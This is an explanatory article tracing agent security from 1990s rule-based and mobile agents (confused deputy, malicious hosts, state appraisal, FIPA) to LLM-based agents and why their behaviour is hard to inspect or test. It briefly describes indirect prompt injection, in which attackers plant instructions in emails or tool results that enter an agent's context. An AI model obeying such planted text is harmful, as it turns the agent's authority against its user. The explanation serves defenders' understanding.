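# From Software Agents to LLM-Based Agents: What Changed in Security and Trust

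## What is a software agent, and what does it mean to trust one?

A software agent is a computer program that carries out a task or pursues a goal for a person or organisation, choosing at least some of the steps itself. In the 1990s, researchers used the term for programs that filtered email, bargained with other programs or sequenced aircraft for landing. Since about 2023, people have mostly used it for systems in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next action. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such an agent may read its user's email, run commands on the user's computer or spend the user's money.

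Anyone who lets a program act for them has to decide what it may do and how to limit the damage if it does something else. Computer security researchers have worked on this problem since people first shared computers, and much of the field's vocabulary dates from that period.

### The word "agent"

In the 1990s, researchers who described their agents often heard that these sounded just like computer programs. Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to improve on the usual reply in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* They collected ten existing definitions of an agent and found no agreement among them. The broadest, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, included anything that can be viewed as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser objected that every program fits this definition, because one can always call its input sensing and its output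 acting. An IBM white paper offered a definition closer to everyday speech, in which an agent carries out operations on behalf of a user or another program, with some independence and some knowledge of the user's goals. Franklin and Graesser asked whether this would include a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month.

Franklin and Graesser found two ordinary meanings behind the ten definitions. An agent can be one who acts, or "one who acts in place of another with permission", as an estate agent does. They chose to define the first, since anyone who acts in place of another also acts. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A software agent's "own agenda" is only the set of goals that a designer built in.

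A thermostat qualifies as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because it senses the temperature and its one action changes the temperature it will sense next. They accepted this result as a risk of defining anything. The payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the writer types might pass. The definition does not mention permission, although for security that is the more important half of what "agent" means.

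Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, had already remarked that in artificial intelligence the word "agent" had all but lost the sense of acting on someone else's behalf. Shoham defines an agent as an entity whose state people view as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, so whether something is an agent depends on how people describe it. One could describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is coherent but useless, because we understand switches well enough without it. Shoham quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who made the same point that mental terms are easiest to apply to machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely.

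Shoham also built AGENT-0, a small programming language for such agents. At regular intervals, an agent reads its new messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out any commitments that are due. A message can inform, make a request, or cancel a request. The programmer writes the rules for entering into commitments. In one of Shoham's examples, simplified here, an agent commits to an action if it believes the agent requesting it is a friend. Most of the specific actions are unknown when the programmer writes the program and arrive later in messages, but the code contains the conditions for accepting them. The agents apply no such conditions to facts. Shoham calls them "completely gullible" because they adopt any fact another agent tells them, and adds that deciding which information to believe will ultimately require a theory of authority.

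A related design went further into practice. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) described agents that store beliefs about the environment, desires (their objectives) and intentions (the courses of action they have chosen). On each cycle the agent reads a queue of events, lists its options, selects some, executes the next step, and drops any intention it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil. In working systems the options come from a library of plans written by people. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions or subgoals.

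Rao and Georgeff's main example was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then in trials at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind and ordering the landings. An aircraft can arrive at its assigned time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but the plans contained only the trajectories that used the least fuel, so an aircraft agent could choose only among those. Rao and Georgeff wanted designers to be able to verify that agents in a known environment would show "all and only the desired behaviours". AGENT-0 programs and the agents in OASIS are *rule-based agents*, meaning software agents whose choices follow from rules or plans that their programmers wrote.

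The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) again made acting for someone central to the definition when it addressed the security of agents. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999) defines a software agent as a program that can exercise the authority of an individual or organisation, work autonomously toward a goal, and meet and interact with other agents. It may stay on one computer or be a *mobile agent*, which moves with its code and state from one computer to another while it works. The computer and software on which a mobile agent runs form its *agent platform*. NIST withdrew the document in 2018, noting that technology had become significantly more complex.

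Recent definitions are shorter. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects definitions of "agent", had avoided the word for a couple of years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. His *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) offers this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." But a few weeks later OpenAI told journalists that an agent is a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user, which Willison found much too vague. OpenAI's definition is also very close to the one IBM had written thirty years earlier, and the question about the payroll program applies to it just as well. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, still considered the term unsettled. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) offers a working description of an agent as a system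 that carries out "goal-directed tasks" for a user with the help of external tools.

| Definition | Acts for | Goal | Source of the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoham, 1993 | no condition | commitments | in AGENT-0, a programmer's rules |
| Rao and Georgeff, 1995 | no condition | desires | plans that people write |
| Franklin and Graesser, 1996 | no condition | "its own agenda" | open |
| Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999 | an individual or organisation | a goal | open |
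| Willison, 2025 | no condition | a goal | a large language model |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2026 | a user | goal-directed tasks | open |

All six definitions include goals in some form and the idea that the system works without constant guidance. Only those written with security in mind explicitly include acting for someone. The general definitions don't specify how the agent chooses its next action, so they fit both an OASIS aircraft agent, which picks from a library of plans, and a system that uses a language model to decide what to do.

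### How an LLM-based agent works

An *LLM-based agent* is a system in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions based on the results of earlier ones. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, assembles the model's input, runs the actions and stores the memory. A *tool* is a function that the model can call through the harness, such as one that reads a file or sends an email.

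Suppose a user asks such an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and put the due date in a calendar.

1. The harness assembles the context: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and anything relevant from memory.
2. The model receives this text and generates a reply. The reply is either a final answer or a *tool call*, here a request to search the mailbox for "plumber invoice".
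3. The harness runs the search, perhaps after checking a permission or asking the user.
4. The harness appends the result, the text of the invoice, to the context.
5. The model receives the longer context and replies again, this time with a call to the calendar tool. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and the harness shows that reply to the user.

Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, follows this pattern. Its harness can work with different models, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), so model and harness are separate parts that different companies may supply. The prompt grows with every step, but each model has a context window, which limits the total text of input and output in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust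 the window, so the harness also has to manage what the context contains. Whatever a tool returns, including an email from a stranger, goes into the same context as the user's request. Attackers exploit this by placing instructions in such content, which is called *indirect prompt injection*.

People had expected agents for a long time. In a 1984 interview that Willison reproduces, Steve Jobs predicted computers that would anticipate what their users want, and thought the idea would start to mature in the late 1980s or early 1990s. Agents built on language models spread much later and much faster. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting these agents to outside data and tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, by June 2026 the best agents could reliably plan and carry out long sequences of actions on their own.

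### Trust, authority and the reference monitor

In computer security, to trust a component means to depend on it. People can trust a program in this sense without thinking well of it, because nothing else prevents its errors from causing damage. A *trust assumption* is something a security design relies on without checking, so the design fails if the assumption is false. A password system, for example, relies on the assumption that only the owner of an account knows its password.

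A *principal* is the person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action is taken. When a payroll program pays salaries for a finance department, the department is the principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that supplied much of this vocabulary, also treats the principal as the party accountable for what happened. *Authority* is the set of actions that a program is able and permitted to take. The tutorial gives the example of an airline whose booking clerks may make and cancel reservations for passengers they can name, but may not print the passenger list. The airline withholds that authority so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

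Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial sets out the rule of *least privilege*, which is that every program and every user should have only the authority the job needs. For example, a program that prints payslips should be able to read the salary file but not change it. Their main reason for the rule is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

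A rule of this kind needs something to enforce it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's advice on protecting such a system from malicious users with legitimate accounts. The panel recommended a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access against a policy and that no program can bypass. For instance, when a program tries to open the salary file, the monitor checks whether the program's user may read it and blocks access if not.

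Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel then compared a real operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system ran. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Penetration teams had broken into GCOS III several times. Anderson notes that even a perfect monitor depends on trust assumptions, such as that the system correctly identifies every user at all times and that guards and locks protect the machine.

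### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A program can also do harm even when every access check works as designed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and kept it in a directory called SYSX. A user could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a special licence to write files in that directory.

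The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with rightful access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file alone, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence.

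Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its licence. The compiler could not tell the operating system which of them it meant to use for a given file. Such a program is a *confused deputy*, one that can be tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Least privilege would have helped only in part. A licence for the statistics file alone would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it. The access check did not help either, because it established only that the compiler was allowed to write the file, not whose wish the compiler was carrying out.

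Tymshare first added a command that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two, and not all authority concerned access to files. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to an object. With capabilities, the compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. Each ticket identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so the compiler no longer looks up a file name under whatever authority it has. A user with no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a ticket for it.

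## How were agents secured before language models?

Tymshare's staff had installed the compiler that overwrote their billing file, but a mobile agent comes from outside, and the people who run the computer it arrives on may never have heard of its programmers. When the agent leaves, it takes whatever it has collected with it.

In the 1990s mobile agents looked like a good answer to slow and unreliable networks. Someone who needed an unusual search of a large database could send a small program to the database instead of downloading the data, and could disconnect while the program ran. People had been sending programs to distant computers since the 1960s, and web browsers already downloaded small Java programs, but each of those programs ran in one place. A mobile agent could visit several companies in turn and carry its results from one to the next. *Security for Mobile Agents*, by Farmer,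 Guttman and Swarup, pointed out that in many of the most natural applications these companies would be competitors. Designers therefore could not expect them to trust one another.

### Who could attack whom

In their 1999 guide for NIST, Jansen and Karygiannis simplified agent systems to two components, the agent and the platform that runs it, and sorted threats by attacker and target.

An agent can attack a platform by posing as another agent, either to gain access or to shift the blame for its actions. It can read data that an earlier agent left in temporary storage. It can also use up the machine's processor time, perhaps only because of a programming error. Organisations had long tried to catch such errors by reviewing and testing code before running it, but a platform for mobile agents has to run code that nobody there has reviewed.

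A platform can attack the agents it runs, and its operator has nearly every advantage. The platform can record each instruction an agent executes and read any data the agent carries unencrypted. It can also hold back an agent's order to a stock market, or change "sell" to "buy". Even if the agent's messages are encrypted, the platform can see who the agent communicates with. If an agent exchanges messages with a travel agency, the platform's administrators can guess that its user will soon be away from home, and they could tell burglars.

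Agents can attack each other too. One might pose as a well-known shop to obtain credit card numbers, or flood another with messages. Where agents are charged for processor time, the victim's owner pays for handling those messages. An agent may also later deny that a transaction took place. The platform cannot prevent this, but it can keep records that help settle the dispute.

The last group of threats comes from outside the platform, including from agents and platforms elsewhere on the network. For example, someone who intercepts an order to buy shares can resend it several times, so that the agent buys far more than its owner intended.

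Most agent systems addressed these threats under the same assumptions, which Jansen and Karygiannis describe. These systems assumed that the agent trusts its *home platform*, the one where it starts, and that this platform and any others trusted equally have no exploitable flaws and do not behave maliciously. They also assumed that everyone can check digital signatures through a working system of certificates.

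### Protecting the platform

A platform can treat a visiting agent like any other untrusted program, running it in a separate area with a reference monitor at the border. *Software-based fault isolation* does this by rewriting the agent's machine code before it runs, so that every memory access stays inside the agent's own segment. This works without any information about the agent's author, but it depends completely on the tool that rewrites the code. When programs exchange data often, software-based isolation has much less overhead than separating them in hardware.

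*Safe code interpretation* suits agents written in languages that another program, the interpreter, executes command by command. The interpreter can refuse a dangerous command or substitute a harmless version. For example, Jansen and Karygiannis would refuse the command that runs an arbitrary string of data as a program. Safe Tcl used two interpreters, the first of which screened the agent's commands before they reached the second. Java checked code when loading it, and its security manager then mediated every access to system resources. These designs rely on someone having correctly separated safe commands from harmful ones. Java at the time also had no way to limit a single agent's memory or processor time, so even a well-confined agent could stall the machine.

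Confinement does not establish whose agent the platform is running, so designers used *signed code*. The signer computes a short fingerprint of the code and encrypts it with a private key that nobody else has. The platform decrypts the fingerprint with the signer's public key and compares it with the fingerprint of the code it received. The two differ if anyone changed the code on the way. Many mobile agent systems took the user's signature as evidence of whose authority the agent ran under.

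A signature doesn't show whether the code is any good. Jansen and Karygiannis compared an author's signature to the shrink wrap on boxed software, which leaves all the licence's disclaimers in force. They were uneasy about Authenticode, Microsoft's signing system, because many users had begun to treat a signature as a reason to trust the program. An independent review would be better evidence, but government evaluations of computer systems had shown that good reviews were hard to get in a reasonable time.

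*Proof-carrying code* requires an agent's developer to supply a mathematical proof that the agent is safe. For example, if a platform allows an agent to read only memory cells 0 to 99, the proof must show that the agent never reads any other cell.

1. The platform publishes this rule.
2. The author writes the agent together with a proof that it obeys the rule, and sends both.
3. The platform derives from the machine code itself a statement that has to be true if the code is safe. Here it is that whenever the program reads cell *i*, *i* lies between 0 and 99.
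4. The platform checks that the proof establishes exactly this statement. If it does, the agent can run without further checks.

If someone changes a loop in transit to run to cell 500, the platform derives a different statement and the old proof no longer matches it. If a change does pass the check, the altered program still obeys the rule. The platform doesn't need cryptography or trust in the author, since the hard work lies in writing the proof. By 1999 researchers had shown that the method worked for memory safety and might extend to resource limits. They still lacked a standard way to write security policies, good tools for producing proofs, and a way to keep proofs short. The guarantee also covers only what the policy states, so an agent with a proof of memory safety can still order the wrong goods.

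### When the code is intact and the agent is not

None of these methods deals well with an attack that Farmer and colleagues found while designing an intrusion detection system. One of their agents travels from a trusted computer to a suspect one, runs a standard Unix command that lists the programs running there, and brings the list back. The agent stores the addresses of both computers as variables. An attacker who controls the suspect computer can swap the two addresses, set the agent back to the start of its program and return it. The agent's code is unchanged and its signature is still valid, but it now lists the programs on the trusted computer and delivers that list to the attacker.

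Signing the variables as well would not work, because they have to change as the agent travels. Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996) proposed *state appraisal* instead, in another paper titled *Security for Mobile Agents*. The agent carries a function that examines its current state whenever a platform is about to run it. Their *Trust Management for Mobile Agents* describes how the function returns a set of permits based on what it finds. The agent's author and owner can each supply such a function, and they sign it along with the code so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

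Suppose a customer wants two printers of the same model and will pay at most $600 for both. Her agent must collect prices from shops A, B and C, return home, and order from the cheapest. The signed part of the agent contains its code, the list of shops and the two limits. The changing part contains the quotes and the number of printers still to buy. One appraisal function checks that every quote comes from a shop on the list. Another checks that the agent will not buy more than two printers or spend more than $600. If any of these checks fails, the agent gets no permits. If it passes but one of the three quotes is missing, it may show its results but not pay.

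Shop A asks $290 for a printer, shop B asks $260, and shop C, the last stop, asks $275. Shop C's operator opens the agent's state, raises B's quote to $280 so that C becomes the cheapest, and changes the number of printers still to buy from 2 to 20. When the agent returns home, the signature is valid, but the planned purchase of 20 printers for $5,500 exceeds the limits of 2 printers and $600. The appraisal function therefore withholds every permit, and the agent cannot place an order or charge the customer's card.

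If C's operator had changed only B's quote, the agent would have returned with a plan to buy two printers for $550. Every check would have succeeded because a price of $280 looks plausible, and the customer would have paid $30 more than necessary. The developers of state appraisal acknowledged this limit, according to Jansen and Karygiannis, who also doubted that anyone could foresee the subtler attacks when an agent has so many possible states.

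A *path history* adds a record of where the agent has been. Each platform appends an entry naming itself and the next stop, with a signature that also covers the previous entry. A platform can use the history to turn away an agent that has visited somewhere it distrusts, but this takes more work as the journey gets longer. In the printer example, the history would prove that C handled the agent, but not what C's operator did with it.

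Preventing the $30 loss requires protecting the quotes themselves. In one scheme that Jansen and Karygiannis describe, each platform signs its own result, links it to all earlier ones and encrypts it with the public key of the agent's owner. Shop C then could not read B's quote, or replace it without being detected. The agent could no longer compare prices on the way, but it should not do that anyway. Farmer and colleagues concluded that, in general, an agent should make its critical decisions only on hosts that its owner has reason to trust.

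### The malicious host

A *host* is a computer that runs visiting agents, and the *malicious host problem* is how to protect an agent from its host. Farmer and colleagues sorted the security goals for mobile agents into those that looked impossible, easy, or possible with new research. Most of the goals that seemed impossible concerned the host.

An agent's owner cannot find out whether a competitor's host runs the agent faithfully. The competitor won't let the owner log in to inspect the machine. A checking program on that machine might be fake, and so might a second program that checks the first. Test agents with known answers would catch only a careless host, because a careful one would interfere only in a few unusual but important cases. The owner can't check the result either, because an owner who already knew it would not have needed to send the agent.

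An agent also cannot carry a secret key or a credit card number in usable form to a host its owner doesn't trust. The host must be able to read the key to use it, and "someone will peek." Encrypting the key doesn't solve the problem, because the host then needs another key to decrypt it.

A server could also tamper with an agent to hurt a competitor rather than to steal. In an example from the same paper, an agent visits two competing airlines to book two seats, and the second airline is cheaper. The first airline's server changes the number of seats from 2 to 100 before the agent leaves. The agent then reserves 100 seats on the rival's flight, the rival believes the flight is full, and later customers have to fly with the first airline.

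One partial defence, *execution tracing*, requires each host to log the statements the agent executed, sign the entries that depended on outside input, and hand over a fingerprint of the whole log. If a result looks suspicious, the owner can demand the full log, check it against the fingerprint and the code, and identify the host that cheated. Hosts have to keep very large logs, and nobody looks at them until something seems wrong, so a shop that reduced a customer's savings by $30 would probably never have to produce its log.

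*Computing with encrypted functions* is more ambitious, because it would let a host run a program without learning what the program computes. In Jansen and Karygiannis's version, Alex wants the value of his function *f* for Barb's input *x*, without showing her *f*. He encrypts *f* into another function, E(*f*), and sends her a program that computes E(*f*). Barb runs it on *x* and returns the result, which Alex decrypts to get *f*(*x*).

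Some encryption schemes let anyone add two encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With such a scheme, Alex can have Barb's machine compute *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 5 without revealing the 3 or the 5. Alex sends both numbers encrypted. If Barb's *x* is 4, her machine adds four copies of the encrypted 3 to the encrypted 5 and returns an encrypted 17. Barb can see that the function multiplies by one number and adds another, but not which numbers. If the same method worked for a function that produces digital signatures, an agent could sign documents on a hostile host without exposing its key. In 1999 researchers were still looking for encryption schemes that could handle arbitrary functions. Even a perfect scheme would not stop a host from refusing to run the agent or from running it repeatedly.

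The practical advice was therefore to limit what could be lost if a mobile agent was compromised. Jansen and Karygiannis suggest sending out a "window shopping" agent that can only read public prices. A second agent holds the signing key and completes the purchase, and it never leaves a trusted platform. An owner can also restrict an agent to hosts known in advance. The Jumping Beans system made each agent return to a secure central host after every stop, but all agents then depended on that one machine.

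### Agents as guards

Some researchers concluded from these difficulties that mobile agents were not worthwhile. Jansen, Mell and colleagues (1999), who proposed using agents for defence in *Applying Mobile Agents to Intrusion Detection and Response*, replied that such work had assumed a completely open system with every possible threat. They argued that within one organisation, where few people were authorised to launch agents, platforms could require strong authentication and the remaining risk would be much smaller.

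Roaming agents could check machines for signs of a break-in, so each machine did not need the full set of tests. A Japanese project already had agents that traced intruders. When a sensor detected something an intruder might have left behind, a central manager sent an agent to that machine. That agent started a second one to gather evidence there, then moved on toward the place where the intrusion seemed to have begun. In AAFID, a project at Purdue University, the agents appeared to stay where administrators had put them.

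A mobile agent that detects intrusions also brings a fresh copy of its detection code, which helps if an intruder has tampered with the copy on the machine. But the intruder can alter the platform so that arriving agents detect nothing wrong. Jansen and colleagues state that mobile agents would not make it easier to detect an attack from a single vantage point, and would often slow detection down.

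A guard agent may need administrator privileges to remove an intruder, so an attacker who introduced a false guard would gain those privileges too. Jansen and colleagues propose that platforms run only agents signed by a security administrator. Signing keeps attackers from changing an agent's code, but the researchers concede that an attacker might still make the agent act maliciously by altering its data.

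Farmer and colleagues at MITRE had met the same difficulty with their own defensive agents, which they named "cybercops". Their design divides a network into domains, each with one protected computer that all agents in the domain trust. They treat every other machine as untrusted, because attackers may already control it. The reply of Jansen and colleagues is therefore only partly right. A closed organisation can know who launched its agents, but agents that hunt intruders have to visit machines that may be hostile.

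### Agents that talked to each other

Other agents stayed in one place and worked by exchanging messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit standards body founded in 1996, wrote the leading specifications for them. A FIPA message begins with a *performative*, a word such as "request", "refuse" or "inform" that identifies the kind of act. The standard defines each performative by what the sender believes, desires and intends, so that agents from different makers can interpret one another's messages.

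On platforms built to the FIPA standard, agents found each other through two services that were themselves agents. One kept a register of all agents on the platform, and the other kept a directory of the services they offered. Poslad and Calisti, in *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms*, examined how much everyone relied on these two services. The register recorded identities, but the standard did not require anyone to verify them. If an agent crashed, another could take over its name before it recovered. The directory gave details of service providers to anyone who asked. Its entries had no length limit, so a hostile provider could fill its storage with one very long description.

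FIPA published a security specification in 1998. It let an agent mark a message's envelope as needing, for example, high confidentiality, and left the encryption to the software that transported messages. No FIPA-based system reported using it. FIPA later declared it obsolete, and the specification that replaced its companion document on agent management did not mention security. Some people in the field defended this gap, arguing that security was a job for specialists and belonged in the software underneath the agents. They also argued that many agents ran on private networks among cooperating partners. Poslad and Calisti accepted that a private network might be enough protection for well-behaved agents inside one enterprise, but developers were by then putting agents on the open internet.

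As a modest minimum, Poslad and Calisti asked that agents and the central services prove their identities to each other and that private channels be available for messages. Neither measure would make an agent honest. Under FIPA's definition of "inform", the receiver learns what the sender believes only if the sender is truthful, and Poslad and Calisti thought that FIPA could not, and should not, prevent agents from being "economical with the truth".

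### Six assumptions

The guide by Jansen and Karygiannis, which NIST withdrew in 2018, described protecting agents as much harder than protecting platforms. It offered no general way to detect what a hostile host does to an agent's state.

The designs of this period nevertheless relied on a fairly consistent picture of what an agent is. The six assumptions below are reconstructed from the mechanisms and texts above, since nobody at the time listed them. The closest equivalent is in *Security Issues in Mobile Code Systems*, where David Chess of IBM listed assumptions behind ordinary computer security and paired each with its opposite for programs that move between computers.

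1. *An agent's code fixes its behaviour, and people can inspect that code.* Proof-carrying code depends on this entirely, and so does any review before signing. Jansen and Karygiannis doubted that reviewers could keep up. Farmer and colleagues had a deeper doubt, since their agent with the swapped addresses served the attacker without any change to its code. State appraisal tries to rescue the assumption by inspecting the state as well.

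2. *Data does not become instructions.* A safe interpreter enforces this when it refuses to run a string of data as a program. The warning by Jansen and colleagues about altered data comes close to denying it. Still, the altered data could only steer an agent among actions that its code already contained.

3. *An agent does what its owner programmed, apart from bugs.* A platform that accepts the owner's signature as authority for whatever the code does relies on this. Appraisal functions rely on it too, because someone has to know in advance what a normal state looks like. But Jansen and Karygiannis expected most users to download their agents rather than write them. In one US Army project that Jansen and colleagues describe, a genetic algorithm assembled agents from fragments of code, so no programmer had written the finished agent.

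4. *Messages between agents have agreed meanings.* FIPA's performatives exist to guarantee this. Poslad and Calisti did not question the definitions, only whether senders would live up to them.

5. *An agent's identity leads to someone answerable.* Certificates, signed path histories and audit logs all serve this purpose. FIPA's standard did not require authentication, however, and Farmer and colleagues observed that a copy of an agent bears the same signature as the original. Chess rejected the assumption for mobile code. It may be impossible to find a person behind a program's action, and it is unsafe to suppose that any particular person intended it.

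6. *If an agent has permission for an action, the action is proper.* A reference monitor checks permission and nothing else. Hardy's compiler had permission to write to the billing file. Chess objected that the rights of the user who runs a program cannot settle the matter, because the program may not reflect what that user wants. Jansen and Karygiannis add the case of an agent that proves its identity, obeys every security policy of the platform and spreads false information. They suggest logging its conversations to expose the deception, which would be expensive, and they see little chance of preventing it if the agent has no reputation to lose.

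## What changes when a language model chooses the actions?

The first of the six assumptions was that an agent's code determines its behaviour and that people can inspect that code. In an LLM-based agent, the model determines most of the behaviour, and no programmer wrote the model line by line.

### Two agents with the same job

Suppose an accounting firm wants an agent to sort its incoming mail. The agent can move a message to the Bills folder, move it to Junk or forward it to the duty manager. A rule-based agent might follow three rules:

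1. If the sender is on the supplier list and the subject contains "invoice", move the message to Bills.
2. If the sender is not in the address book and the subject contains "prize", move it to Junk.
3. If the subject contains "urgent", forward it to the duty manager.

An LLM-based agent instead gets a single instruction to file bills, throw out junk and forward anything urgent. Its harness passes each message to the model in full, and the model replies with a call to one of the three tools or with no call.

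Someone who reads the three rules knows what the agent will do with any message. She will notice that it leaves a supplier's "Your bill for May" in the inbox, and that any stranger can reach the duty manager by writing "urgent" in the subject line. The LLM-based agent would probably handle both messages better. But its harness code only assembles the context, calls the model and runs whichever tool the reply names. A reviewer can tell from this code that the agent cannot delete mail, because it has no tool for that, but not which messages it will forward.

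The action a language model chooses depends on its weights, the numbers that its training produced. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a model uses them. The input becomes a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns these into long lists of numbers, then compares the last list with a stored one for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the scores become probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks the next token. This repeats until the reply is complete, and the harness then reads the reply as an action. A reviewer who has the weights can test the model on a message and see what happens, but she has no rule about invoices to look up. In the introduction to its research series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic writes of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

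Testing also gives weaker results. The three rules depend on five yes-or-no questions, so 32 test messages cover every combination. The LLM-based agent reads the whole message, and Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of twenty tokens, so testers can only try a sample. If the agent handles 1,000 typical messages without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a firm that receives 100 messages a day might see a mistake every three or four days.

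Most of those mistakes would do little harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as the common pattern for agents: most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%. A sample of ordinary mail also doesn't show how an agent would handle messages specially crafted by an attacker.

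A signature can cover a model's weights as easily as an agent's rules, and it detects tampering equally well in both. If the signed files are unchanged, last year's review of the rules still applies, but for the weights only last year's test results carry over. A firm that rents its model over the internet usually cannot check the weights, and the provider may switch to a new version.

Proofs can still cover part of the LLM-based agent. It is easy to prove that the rule-based agent never junks mail from someone in the address book, because only rule 2 junks anything and it excludes those senders. A programmer can get the same guarantee for the LLM-based agent by making the harness check the address book before it runs the Junk tool. The proof then concerns only the harness and holds whatever the model replies. Such proofs may soon be much easier to produce, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red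 Team* reports that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. But nobody can prove that the agent forwards every urgent message, because nobody has defined "urgent" precisely enough.

### Randomness, context and the missing specification

People often call LLM-based agents unpredictable because their output is random. Randomness is the easiest part of the problem to fix.

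Suppose that for one particular invoice the model gives a 97% probability to the Bills folder and 3% to Junk. If the decoder draws at random, about three of every hundred copies of this invoice end up in Junk. A decoder that always takes the most probable option would send them all to Bills. Even random draws are repeatable, because they come from a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal write the model's output as

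*Y* = *D*(*P*, *R*),

where *P* stands for the probabilities that the model computes from its context, *R* for the state of the random number generator and *D* for the decoding procedure. With all of these fixed, and the weights and the numerical details of the hardware too, the same input always gives the same output.

Commercial services rarely fix all of them. They process many customers' requests together, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the machine adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the same work took about 61.5% longer as a result, and describes another project's proposal to accept such a slowdown only for requests that need repeatable output. Repeatable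 output lets an investigator replay an incident exactly, but it does not help anyone foresee what the agent will do with the next message.

When a language model chooses the actions, the difficulty is *sensitivity to context*. Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent still succeeds when users rephrase a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", or when a database returns its fields in a different order. They separately measure consistency, which is whether repeated runs of an identical task end the same way. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that files an invoice correctly in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in half of them scores 0. An agent that misfiles the invoice every time scores 1, so a high score does not mean that the agent is right. Across 15 models, they found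 that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their tests did not include deliberate attacks.

Engineers can reduce an agent's sensitivity to irrelevant details, but the firm wants an agent that responds to what a message says. The rule-based agent is easy to predict partly because it never reads the body of a message. Any agent that reads the body lets the sender influence what it does, and *indirect prompt injection* exploits this.

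The third difficulty is that the agent has no *specification*, meaning a statement of the correct action for each input. This would remain true even if the agent gave the same answer every time and ignored every irrelevant detail. The three rules are a specification, although perhaps a bad one. "Forward anything urgent" leaves open whether a polite reminder from the tax office counts, and two managers might disagree. The firm can specify limits, such as never sending mail outside the company, and enforce them with ordinary code. Rabanser and colleagues check such constraints, including a ban on exposing personal data, but they use another language model to judge whether an agent has broken them.

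So the second half of the assumption fails. Given fixed weights, context and random numbers, code does determine what an LLM-based agent does, but people cannot work out the result by reading the code.

### What interpretability can tell a defender

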